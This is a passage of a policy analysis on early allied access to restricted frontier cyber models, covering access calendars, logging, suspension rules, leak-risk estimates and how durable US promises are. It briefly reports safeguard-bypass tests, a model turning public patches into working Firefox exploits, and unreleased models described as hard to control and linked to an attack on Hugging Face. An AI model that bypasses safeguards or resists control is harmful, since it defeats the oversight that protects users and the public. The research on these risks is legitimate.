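Merchant would go further, with government access at full parity with American deployments and without unreasonable restrictions on use. She also wants Australian businesses to get new models as promptly as American ones. Her economic argument reasonably supports equal treatment, but it does not justify putting Australian businesses ahead of Japanese ones, because a software company's gain from a month's head start would come partly at its competitors' expense.

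Offensive use would be harder to settle. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. Allied signals intelligence agencies might want the same help. A defensive scheme should leave offensive use to separate intelligence agreements, partly because an agency that could use the model for both defense and offense would have a reason to keep some flaws secret for its own operations.

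To limit that problem, the scheme could require users to report every confirmed flaw in shared software to its maintainer within a fixed time, perhaps seven days. Exceptions would need approval from someone outside the agency that found the flaw. The rule would be hard to enforce against an intelligence service, but logs of what the model found would help.

### Hosting and logging

Hosted access should be the default, because the developer can stop it quickly and it creates no extra copy of the weights. RUSI suggests applying established security principles to model access, including least privilege (each user gets only the access the task requires), data minimisation and time limits. This could mean giving each task its own account, which closes automatically when the lead ends.

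Some government work cannot leave classified networks, so Merchant wants companies to make their models available on Australia's classified infrastructure. She describes the Top Secret cloud that Amazon Web Services will operate for Australia, a A$2 billion project that should be running in 2027. Australia could use a model there to examine secret defence code without sending the code to the United States. The developer would have to trust the cloud's operators with its model weights, but would not hand them directly to a foreign agency.

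Transferred weights are also a "depreciating asset", as Merchant puts it, because each new model needs a new transfer. If the right lasts only a month, moving weights into a new classified facility would hardly be worth the effort, so the facility would have to be ready beforehand and receive each model on the day the right began.

The developer needs logs to detect misuse, but the ally does not want an American company to hold descriptions of its unfixed flaws. The scheme could give the developer user identities, times and automated alerts, and keep the prompts and answers in the ally's own storage. After an alert, cleared staff from both sides would examine the relevant logs together. Anthropic's planned system for monitoring data on a customer's own infrastructure would come close to this.

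### The length of the lead

A head start should be long enough for defenders to fix the most serious flaws in their systems, but there is little evidence on how long that takes. Repairs were slow in Glasswing's first weeks, which suggests that a month would be too short to fix most of the flaws a model finds, though it might be enough for the few that an organisation ranks highest.

RUSI asks whether the 30 days in the June order are the minimum necessary for a cyber review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". The bargaining over the May draft makes the second explanation look more likely, and GPT-5.6 went from restricted preview to general release in less than 15 days.

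A fixed maximum of 30 days would at least be predictable. The lead should end sooner if an open model with similar cyber skills comes out, because attackers would then have the capability and secrecy would mainly hold back other defenders. An extension should require a written finding naming the systems still at risk, so that officials could not prolong the lead indefinitely.

### Onward sharing

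The rules should treat access and results differently. An approved user should not share its login, the weights or an unreleased model's answers in bulk, since someone could use those answers to train a copy. Patches should go to everyone who runs the affected software, in any country.

Details of an unfixed flaw need tighter handling. The 2023 bill on joint Five Eyes projects, which DefenseScoop described, would have let each country control the technical data it produced. That rule would work for a flaw in Australia's own tax system but badly for one that Australians found in an American router, because US agencies and the manufacturer would need to know about it at once. A country that finds a flaw in shared software should therefore tell the other governments in the scheme and the software's maintainer, even if the maintainer is outside the five countries.

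Reporting flaws to manufacturers will sometimes reveal that the scheme's members have a new capability. A German manufacturer that received forty serious bug reports in a week could probably guess why. That is acceptable, since the alternative is to leave the flaws unfixed.

### Suspension

Rasser proposes graded remedies instead of a shutdown like the one in June. The developer would have to fix and monitor any narrow bypass of a model's safeguards. If the model gave moderate help to people who misused it, the agency could require narrower access and more logging. Temporary restrictions would follow if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, and an emergency order would be available for an acute threat to national security.

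An allied scheme could apply the same idea to users. If one Australian contractor misused a model, the developer would close that contractor's account, and other Australian users would keep their access. The United States could suspend a whole country only if its government had broken the rules or could not control a serious leak.

Rasser's timetable would need adjusting. Under his proposal, the agency would have 72 hours in an emergency to examine the claim and could then issue a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. The order would lapse if officials missed that deadline. The 30-day limit is sensible for a model on general sale, but an ally with a 30-day lead could lose all of it before receiving a decision. The scheme could require a decision within a week, or not count suspended days toward the ally's lead.

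American law could override a first-use scheme. Sexton describes the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require licensed private auditors to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. Such an order would also apply to allied users unless Congress wrote in an exception.

### Settling disputes

No published proposal explains how the United States and an ally would settle a dispute over access. Rasser would let courts review restrictions on a model, but this would mainly help American companies and their customers. An allied ministry is unlikely to sue the US government, and a lawsuit would in any case last longer than the lead.

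Speed matters more than formality in appeals and disputes. A rejected organisation could receive written reasons and one review by people who had not made the original decision. If governments disagreed, officials could have five days to reach agreement and ministers another five. American officials would probably not let a foreign tribunal overrule them on national security, but they might agree to tell cleared allied officials why they had refused access.

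The remedy is also difficult. Extending the ally's lead would delay everyone else. Giving the ally earlier access to the next model would avoid that delay, but it would not help systems that attackers had broken into in the meantime.

### Three forms of the right

| | Governments only | Vetted defenders in all five countries | Approved list open to other allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Ministries, cyber agencies and government testers | Those bodies, plus infrastructure operators, security firms and software makers | Any organisation that passes vetting in a country that meets the criteria |
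| Main advantage | Few users, many with security clearances | Reaches privately owned power, banking and health systems | Reaches foreign companies whose products the five countries use |
| Main weakness | Most affected systems belong to someone else | Excludes important suppliers in Europe and Asia | More applicants to check and a higher risk of leaks |

A first-use right limited to governments would be the easiest to agree on and police. The United States Studies Centre has suggested something similar, a tier for national security agencies. This right would protect government networks and give officials early warning, but a cyber agency cannot patch a private bank's software. The agency might also struggle to explain an urgent warning to the bank without revealing details of an unreleased model.

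Including vetted defenders would do much more for security. Sexton's proposal to give infrastructure defenders first access fits this form best, if it could extend to defenders in allied countries. However, the group would grow from perhaps a few dozen organizations to hundreds, and a smaller country might struggle to supply enough vetted staff.

The approved list fits the purpose best, because a German controller maker could repair its own products before attackers had the same tool. The list also resembles the "trusted partner" plan that G7 governments discussed in June. But it would no longer be a Five Eyes right in any strong sense. The five countries could keep a smaller advantage, such as automatic eligibility and faster vetting, while organisations elsewhere applied one at a time.

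If security is the aim, the approved list is the better choice. If Washington would accept only a small group at the start, a first-use right for vetted defenders in the five countries could serve as a trial, with a fixed date for admitting others.

### Two calendars for the same model

Suppose a developer delivers a finished model to US reviewers on day 0. The scheme could let allies use the model after the US review or during it.

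| Days | In sequence | In parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | US bodies only | US and allied bodies |
| 30–60 | Five Eyes bodies use the model | General release on day 30 |
| From 60 | General release | Already on general release |

Allied defenders get a 30-day lead over the public whether or not the Americans go first. Letting the Americans go first adds a month in which only they have the model, and the public waits until day 60. The allies benefit from that extra month only through whatever the American review finds before they start.

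The difference grows if attackers obtain a comparable model from elsewhere. If that happens on day 45, allied defenders have had 15 days of use under the sequence and 45 under the parallel calendar, although the public also has access for the last 15 of those 45 days. If it happens on day 25, allied defenders under the sequence have not yet started using the restricted model.

A late American review also causes more trouble under the sequential calendar than under the parallel one. If the review takes 40 days, launching on day 60 as planned cuts the allied lead to 20 days, while keeping the 30-day lead delays the launch to day 70. Under the parallel calendar, the launch slips to day 40 and the allies can keep working.

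The parallel calendar's weakness is that allied users start before anyone has finished checking the model. If American testers found on day 20 that it could break into a widely used military system, hundreds of people abroad might already have had the chance to find out the same thing. The developer could close their accounts, but they would keep whatever they had learned. A compromise would admit allied government testers on day 0 and other defenders on day 10, if the testers had found nothing serious. Those defenders would then have a 20-day lead.

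Washington has moved only part of the way towards this. The reversal that The Straits Times reported in October lets developers give models to AISI before release, but only for safety testing. Rasser expects a 30-day American review to run largely alongside the testing that developers already do. If that is right, allied testers could work in the same period without delaying the launch.

### Where the calendars could fail

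Dual nationals could delay either calendar. An Australian engineer who later became a Russian citizen, for example, would count as Russian under the deemed-export rule. Her employer would have a month to resolve her case before allied use began in the sequence, but would have to resolve it before day 0 in the parallel calendar. If the scheme approved organisations along with their vetted staff, as Commerce did in its June annex, nationality would be one part of the employer's vetting and would not automatically block a login.

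Contractors cause a similar problem. If an outside company runs an allied ministry's network, the ministry may have no one who can use the model. Approving only the ministry would achieve little, but approving everyone who works for the contractor would admit too many people. The ministry should name the contractor's team in advance, including any subcontractors, and take responsibility for it.

Multinational firms often pass security work between offices as the day ends. If a bank has teams in London, Sydney and Singapore, a Five Eyes scheme would deny the Singapore team access to the model. The bank could move some of that team's work to Sydney, but an approved list could simply admit the Singapore team after vetting. Either way, the bank should be free to install the resulting patches in every office, because delaying them in Singapore could leave its whole network open to attack.

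Both calendars end with general release, which may never happen. Anthropic, for example, did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally. If the allied lead lasted until general release, the Five Eyes could keep such a model to themselves indefinitely. The exclusive period should therefore end on a fixed day, day 60 in the sequential calendar or day 30 in the parallel one, whether or not the developer releases the model generally. After that day, vetted defenders in other countries could apply for access, and Five Eyes users would keep ordinary approved access without priority.

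## Allied access weighed against domestic release

Arguments about allied access often conflate two choices: whether allied organisations start using a restricted model before the American public does, and whether the developer delays general release to give them time. A government could choose early access without postponing general release, so that allies use the model during the US review and the public release date stays the same.

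| | Allies start during the US review | General release waits another month for allies |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies | Get allied test results and bug reports early, but more people learn what the model can do before the review ends | Get an extra month to secure their systems before the public has the model |
| Allied defenders | Have a month's lead over the public | Have the same lead, a month later |
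| Small American firms | Wait no longer than before | Wait an extra month |
| Developers | Must vet more users before launch | Also lose or postpone a month of sales |
| Attackers | Have more accounts to try to steal | Cannot misuse a public version for another month, but find more small firms unprepared |

Giving allies early access disadvantages small American firms only if it delays general release, so giving allies access while the model is still under review is the better choice in most cases. If a model is too dangerous to release, the delay should last until its safeguards are ready, whether or not any ally wants access.

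### What a delay costs American users

Many of the largest American technology companies already have access to restricted models, so a longer wait for domestic release mainly affects smaller organisations. The government's clearinghouse for software flaws should get patches to some of them, including rural hospitals, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware). But a patch for commercial software does not fix flaws in code that a hospital wrote itself.

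A firm without the newest model can still fix many vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security's public beta. A firm that has to wait for the newest model mostly loses the chance to find subtler flaws that older models miss.

General release doesn't always solve the problem either, because the public version may block security work. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, investigated a breach this summer, the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Quick vetting may help a small firm in that position more than an earlier public launch would.

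Developers can also release two versions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while initially limiting the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers. Anthropic does much the same with Fable and Mythos. The public then does not have to wait for allied defenders to finish their work, and those defenders can keep the less restricted version after the launch.

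The arrangement depends on the public version's safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested simple ways to bypass safeguards on Claude models and on GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. The techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on the safeguarded Claude models. This result is encouraging, but the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June.

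### An illustrative leak calculation

Every organisation with access to a restricted model adds some risk that an outsider will steal or misuse it. Nobody appears to have published a leak rate for such models, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

If each organisation independently has a 0.1% chance of a serious leak in any month, the chance that none of *n* organisations leaks that month is 0.999^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.999^*n*.

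| Organisations | One month, 0.1% each | Two months, 0.1% each | One month, 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 200 | 18% | 33% | 87% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed leak rate. At 1% a month per organisation, a leak is close to certain with 200 organisations, and the risk is high even with 50.

If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of a leak in a month, expanding access from 50 organisations to 200 raises the overall monthly risk by about 13 percentage points. If each of the 150 newcomers fixes 20 serious flaws in that month, they fix 3,000 in total. Dividing 3,000 by 0.13 gives about 23,000, so on these assumptions the expansion is worthwhile unless a leak would do more harm than leaving 23,000 such flaws unfixed.

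The figure of twenty fixes each is a guess. Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, or roughly 200 each, but Anthropic's update does not include the total they fixed. Later entrants would probably have smaller security teams. The severity ratings may also be too high. Garrity found that, of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

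The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. If allies use hosted models, the developer can close a compromised account, so the harm from a typical leak could be well below the break-even figure. However, a short period of access might be enough to find a few valuable flaws.

The assumption that leaks are independent is weak because organisations share cloud providers, login systems and contractors. One break-in at a shared supplier could expose dozens of them. If leaks tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives, but each incident is worse. In the extreme case where all 200 organisations leak together or not at all, the chance of any leak is 0.1%, the same as for a single organisation.

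Organisations also differ in how well they protect themselves. If ten of the 200 had a 2% monthly risk of a leak and the rest stayed at 0.1%, the monthly chance of at least one leak would rise from 18% to about 32%. Those ten would add slightly more risk than the other 190 combined. Turning away the applicants with the weakest security would therefore reduce the risk more than rejecting well-protected ones because of their nationality, since a badly protected American utility is a bigger risk than a well-protected Australian one.

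### How quickly defenders repair flaws

Repairs were slow in Glasswing's first weeks, and later figures for open-source software are only a little better. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, gave the company's totals on 22 May as 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers and 97 patched. By 2 November the totals had risen to 5,087 and 629, according to Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

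The share of flaws patched doubled from 6% to 12% in about five months. But over that period, Anthropic reported about 640 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. At that pace, maintainers would patch around 200 flaws during a 60-day restricted period, while the backlog would grow by more than 1,000. Schneier complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and the autumn figures only slightly weaken his point.

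The dashboard is an imperfect measure. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers ship without an advisory, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without independent checking, so some of those may be false alarms. But the dashboard counts a patch as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few people have installed it.

In May, Anthropic also estimated a much shorter average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That average may leave out slow repairs, because most of the serious flaws the company had reported were still open at the time.

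Human labour is the main constraint. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Allied organisations that scanned the same open-source projects would mostly lengthen the queue, and some of their findings would be duplicates. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Allied access should add more when the new organisation owns the code, as Mozilla did, or brings engineers who can write fixes. Another Glasswing partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. An allied telecoms company with a similar amount of its own code would be a better candidate than an agency that only reports on code owned by others.

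### The closing lead over open models

Defenders have until attackers get a comparable model to prepare, and that model will probably be open-weight. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared open and closed models on an index of cyber capability from the research group Epoch AI. The best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates the finding to 16 October 2026.

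A 60-day restricted period uses up about 30% of that lead. Vetted defenders can work during this period, so only those who have to wait lose time. A small firm would have roughly four and a half months with the new model, instead of six and a half, before attackers could download something similar.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a shorter estimate of the gap, four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If the gap is four months, a 60-day restriction would use up half of that time. AISI found the larger gap on long simulated attacks, but treated that result as weaker evidence because it came from fewer tests.

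The gap does not seem to have narrowed much since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Chinese model, whose weights were released in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks, a gap of about five months. Neither completed the hardest network.

Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that attackers now had models comparable to Mythos Preview, about five months after its announcement. Epoch AI's index suggests a longer lag, placing GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best models of six to seven months earlier, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's competition with the companies that release open models is another reason for caution about the shorter estimate. By either estimate, defenders' head start is months rather than years.

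The 30% figure assumes that open developers keep improving at the same pace whatever the American companies do. They may not, because some seem to depend on distilling the closed models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through millions of exchanges, according to Axios. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, delaying general release would also delay their models, and defenders would lose less by waiting. But Mythos Preview never went on general release, and Fable 5 had been back on sale for only about six weeks when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

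Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. It held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The company acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once it released them.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that the dispute about access no longer mattered because of advances in open models. This goes too far, because a five-month lead over open models is long enough to repair the most exposed systems, and defenders gain a new lead with each closed model as long as the gap holds. But his argument is a reason against long restricted periods and access processes that take months to admit an ally.

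In October, a run of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as part of an exponential rise in vulnerabilities that will take a long time to level off, and cites a report that emergency responders were strained. Attackers using open models might be part of the cause, but defenders finding more flaws would also lead to more disclosures, so the number of published flaws alone doesn't show which side is ahead.

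### Favouritism, lost sales and other suppliers

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares Conner's worry about favouritism. He told The Register that letting officials help choose early users could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware, which relays the remark, points to the Defense Department's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

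Allied access could make this worse by giving officials something else to trade, such as early access for a British bank in return for a concession on technology taxes. It could also help a little, because allied governments would have their own reasons to demand published criteria. Either way, a shorter exclusive period reduces the problem, since a place on the list is worth less if everyone gets the model in 30 days.

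Allied first access also faces a domestic political objection, because a community bank in Kansas may reasonably ask why a bank in Sydney got an American model first. There is no good answer if the Sydney bank's access delays general release. If it does not, the best answer is that the Kansas bank loses only some of its lead over foreign competitors, and that its software suppliers may learn of flaws sooner.

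The commercial argument is that American developers need foreign customers. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) notes that their growth depends on global adoption, and that they attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025. But a month's delay would probably postpone most foreign sales rather than lose them, and specialised cyber access is likely to be a small part of the business.

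Sudden withdrawals seem more damaging. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, and the EU lost it days later under the export controls. A customer who loses access this way has good reason to pay for a second supplier. Chatham House also warns that such unpredictable policy is bad for investors.

Some suppliers already use this fear in their marketing. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, advertises its Fugu Ultra system as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", Axios reported. The system switches between publicly available models, including American ones, so a new US restriction could still make some of them unavailable. Domyn, an Italian company, has announced an open model covering all 24 official EU languages.

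Chinese models are the cheapest alternative. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older Claude models it roughly matched. Chicago Policy Review argues that Europe would only trade its dependence on the United States for a deeper dependence on China. That argument is persuasive for a Chinese hosted service but less so for open weights, which the provider cannot withdraw. The ally would still depend on a Chinese company for the next version, however.

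Giving allied customers access on a reliable date probably matters more for keeping them than giving it early. A Five Eyes government is unlikely to move sensitive work to a Chinese model over a one-month wait, but it might eventually do so if its access were repeatedly cut off without explanation.

### Sharing findings and patches instead of the model

The United States could limit access to American organisations and share their findings with allies. These organisations would scan widely used software, report flaws to its maintainers, and warn allied governments about the worst ones. No foreign organisation would need a login, so this would avoid the extra leak risk from admitting 150 more users. This approach would also help countries with too few experts to use the model well.

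But this would not cover an ally's own government systems, whose code the ally might not want to hand over. Allies would also have to sort through a large number of reports from American teams. And a list of unfixed flaws is dangerous, since a thief could use it without any AI model. In October, word of the PHP flaws got out early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

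Attackers can also use patches to work out how to exploit the flaws they fix, and they no longer need a restricted model to do it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built a working attack on each of six Firefox releases within 48 hours, for about $1,000 in computing per release. The attacker could read files on a user's computer if the user just visited a web page.

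The $1,000 figure understates the work involved in the experiment. The team spent over $100,000 on the Firefox tests in total. Attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla has since fixed it, which should make such attacks harder. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

Allied governments need to receive patches quickly and at the same time as American agencies. If American agencies install a fix on Monday and allied ones hear about it on Thursday, attackers may have had three days to work out the flaw. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who update slowly, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Keeping the reports private helps, but GLM-5.3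 worked from the fixes themselves.

The encryption warnings of early December 2026 are an example of sharing a conclusion without the details behind it. US officials urged a faster switch to newer encryption because of unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cyber security agency said these discoveries were separate from the encryption research Anthropic had just published, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency therefore presumably knew more than the public did. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their cryptographic findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

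Advice of this kind can work well without access to the model. A British bank can move to newer encryption without knowing how the attack works, because the replacement already exists and is much the same for everyone. But nobody can install a fix for an ordinary software flaw until someone has written it.

The bank also has to take the claim of urgency on trust. Allied codebreaking agencies could check it if Washington gave them the details, which they might also need to judge whether their own older systems were at risk. Secrecy may not last long. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

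Sharing findings is a good default for software that many countries use, and for organisations that could not use the model safely themselves. But it is a poor substitute for access when an ally has its own critical code and capable engineers.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the companies

Developers could also decide not to release their best models to anyone outside the company. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones and hard to control in internal tests. People at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

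A limited version of this already happens. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data, and the company had no plans to release it externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release.

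If a developer kept a model for internal use, neither allies nor the American public would have it, though US agencies might get it through private arrangements. A first-use right could then be worthless, because the model might never go to reviewers or outside users, which is what would trigger the right. Allies who wanted protection against this would have to negotiate terms covering models used inside the company, which developers would probably resist.

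If a developer keeps a model for internal use, only one organisation can leak it, but that organisation holds the weights and may have thousands of staff. Internal use also doesn't protect against a model that misbehaves during its developer's own work. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face.

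Withholding the model could also waste the time before open models catch up. If open developers reach its level five or six months later, attackers will have that capability and most defenders will never have worked with it. The companies could prevent some of this by scanning important software themselves, but they would face the same shortage of people to check the results and fix the flaws.

Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models in-house and sell narrower products built on them. Claude Security, which is built on Mythos 5, already works this way. An allied hospital could get most of what it needs from such a product on the same day as an American hospital, but a team that tests live networks could not get most of what it needs this way.

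## How allies could make promised access dependable

The United States can sincerely promise an ally access today and still have strong reasons to withdraw it later. Allies most want a model when it is far better than the alternatives at finding software flaws, which is also when American officials are most likely to want it kept at home. This is a commitment problem. Both sides might gain from a lasting promise, but the ally can't be sure that Washington will still want to keep it when the ally most wants the model.

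American policy can also change quickly. The White House reversed its block on British testers after only weeks, as Butcher reported. Chavez (2026) recounts in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that President Biden ordered leading developers to share safety test results in 2023, Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in June 2026 Trump introduced a voluntary version of such reviews. Chavez, who has worked on policy for Google and Microsoft, argues that the power to cut off an ally is in permanent law, while promises to use it sparingly usually depend on whoever is president.

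### Which promises survive a change of policy

| Form of promise | Can the US government override it quickly? | What the ally has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Company contract | Yes, by an order to the company | Perhaps compensation, and a duty to restore service later |
| Memorandum with a company | Yes | A contact at the company |
| Non-binding government agreement | Yes, at some diplomatic cost | Grounds for complaint |
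| Statute | Only if the law has an exception | A possible court case |
| Weights held by the ally | It can stop updates, but not easily the copy | A working model that gradually falls behind |

A contract protects an ally from the company's own decisions, but a sanctions or export order overrides it. Microsoft has promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners and to challenge orders to suspend its European operations. Chavez thinks such measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but cannot prevent it.

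Companies may also cut off more service than the law requires, or cut it off before looking for a lawful alternative. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, describes how Adobe announced in 2019 that it would shut off its creative software throughout Venezuela, then obtained a US licence within weeks and restored it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil company, after the EU imposed sanctions on it, and restored them days later. A contract could oblige the company to apply for a licence at once and restore service as soon as it had one.

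Companies promise less in memoranda. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic (Australian Government, 2026) provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute but doesn't commit Anthropic to giving access to any model. Merchant considers Britain's memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI stronger because each commits the company to deploying AI within government.

Agreements between governments can be almost as weak. Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025 covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. Its text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legally binding obligations and takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. Either side can leave, normally with 180 days' notice.

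That notice period did not help Britain in December 2025, when the United States suspended the deal without formally leaving it. British officials blamed American demands for unrelated trade concessions, according to *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (Washington Examiner, 2025). *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted "substantial progress" on trade first. Talks had resumed by late February, initially on nuclear and fusion energy (Miller, 2026, *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume*).

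Even in full operation, the deal would not have guaranteed Britain access to any models. It provides for a closer partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, but the White House still asked companies to withhold models from AISI.

India has an oral assurance. After meeting American officials in June, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's technology ministry, told reporters that access, once provided, would not be cut off. "I think that was ensured," he said (Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, was more cautious in public and spoke of a "gradual, measured approach" (Open Magazine's *US, India Working on Structured Framework for Safe Rollout*). There appears to be no published text, so the two governments could easily disagree later about what was promised.

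US officials have been more explicit with the United Arab Emirates, calling their promise of continued access to American chips "ironclad" as long as the country meets the security terms. Chavez notes that this promise is not law either, but argues that repeating a promise in public makes it harder to break.

A statute would be harder to undo because a president can't repeal one alone. Congress could, for example, bar Commerce from cutting off listed allies without a specific written finding. But the statute would almost certainly allow exceptions for emergencies, and officials would decide what counted as an emergency. The 2018 export control act also has procedural safeguards, but Lutnick still acted within days of Fable 5's launch.

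Promises are most durable when the country making them gives up the means of breaking them. The United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that capability. A president could later change the policy but could not easily refit satellites in orbit. Giving an ally a copy of a model's weights similarly makes access hard to withdraw, but only for that version.

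### Managed dependence and Australia's bargaining assets

In an August 2026 study for the United States Studies Centre, Merchant proposes "managed dependence" for Australia because she believes it cannot become self-sufficient in frontier AI. Australia would still rely on American models but make good terms of access an explicit aim of its AI strategy. It would seek models as capable as those available to Americans, and reliable American-run computing in Australia for sensitive work.

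The formal commitments she recommends from Washington, AI developers and data-centre companies would serve partly as political protection. Once Washington had publicly named Australia a priority partner and American companies had built there, cutting Australia off would be more embarrassing and expensive.

The government commitment would come through a US-Australia Technology Prosperity Deal. According to the White House, the two countries agreed in October 2025 to "develop and launch" one. Ten months later, Merchant was still urging Australia to finish the negotiations, and there has been no clear report of a signing since.

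Australia has more bargaining power with data-centre companies, because they need planning approval and grid connections. Merchant proposes granting these in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price for sensitive government and commercial work. Such commitments could stop a provider from diverting Australian customers' computing power to larger markets, but they could not make it run a model that Washington had barred.

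How good a deal Australia gets depends on what it can offer. In Merchant's analysis, an asset gives leverage if the AI supply chain can't work without it, the United States can't design around it, and few others can supply it. She examines minerals, computing sites and assurance (the testing of models), and concludes that none yet gives Australia the leverage it needs.

Minerals come closest. Besides its strong projected position in two magnet metals, Australia is on course to supply 32% of the processed gallium produced outside China, and a second plant would raise that to 55%. Gallium is used in semiconductors. Australia's projected share of lithium is only about 14%, compared with about 62% for Chile and Argentina together. These figures assume every announced project opens on time and runs at full capacity, so Australia's actual shares may differ.

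Australia is replaceable as a place to run models. American cloud companies have disclosed investment commitments of about US$16.5 billion there, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. Merchant wants Australia to host the training of frontier models as well, which requires more trust and a lot of energy. Australia's land and solar power could be attractive because a data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection. The Australian government also wants frontier training there, and its cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI about it, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026).

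Australia's general testing is not scarce either, since ten governments now belong to the international network of AI testing bodies. Merchant proposes that Australia's institute specialise in national security evaluations and bring the Five Eyes together to test adversaries' models. The institute could draw on the Australian Signals Directorate, which has a ten-year, A$9.9 billion programme to expand its cyber capabilities.

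Merchant rules out threatening to withhold any of these assets, because a threat would damage the trust that makes an ally's contribution valuable. She expects Australia to gain what she calls cooperative leverage by being indispensable. This may well improve Australia's treatment in routine decisions, such as how soon a company launches there, but it is less convincing in an emergency. An official who thinks a model is dangerous is unlikely to consider gallium, and if Australia will keep supplying it regardless, a short suspension of access would do Washington little harm.

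### What Pax Silica members got for contributing

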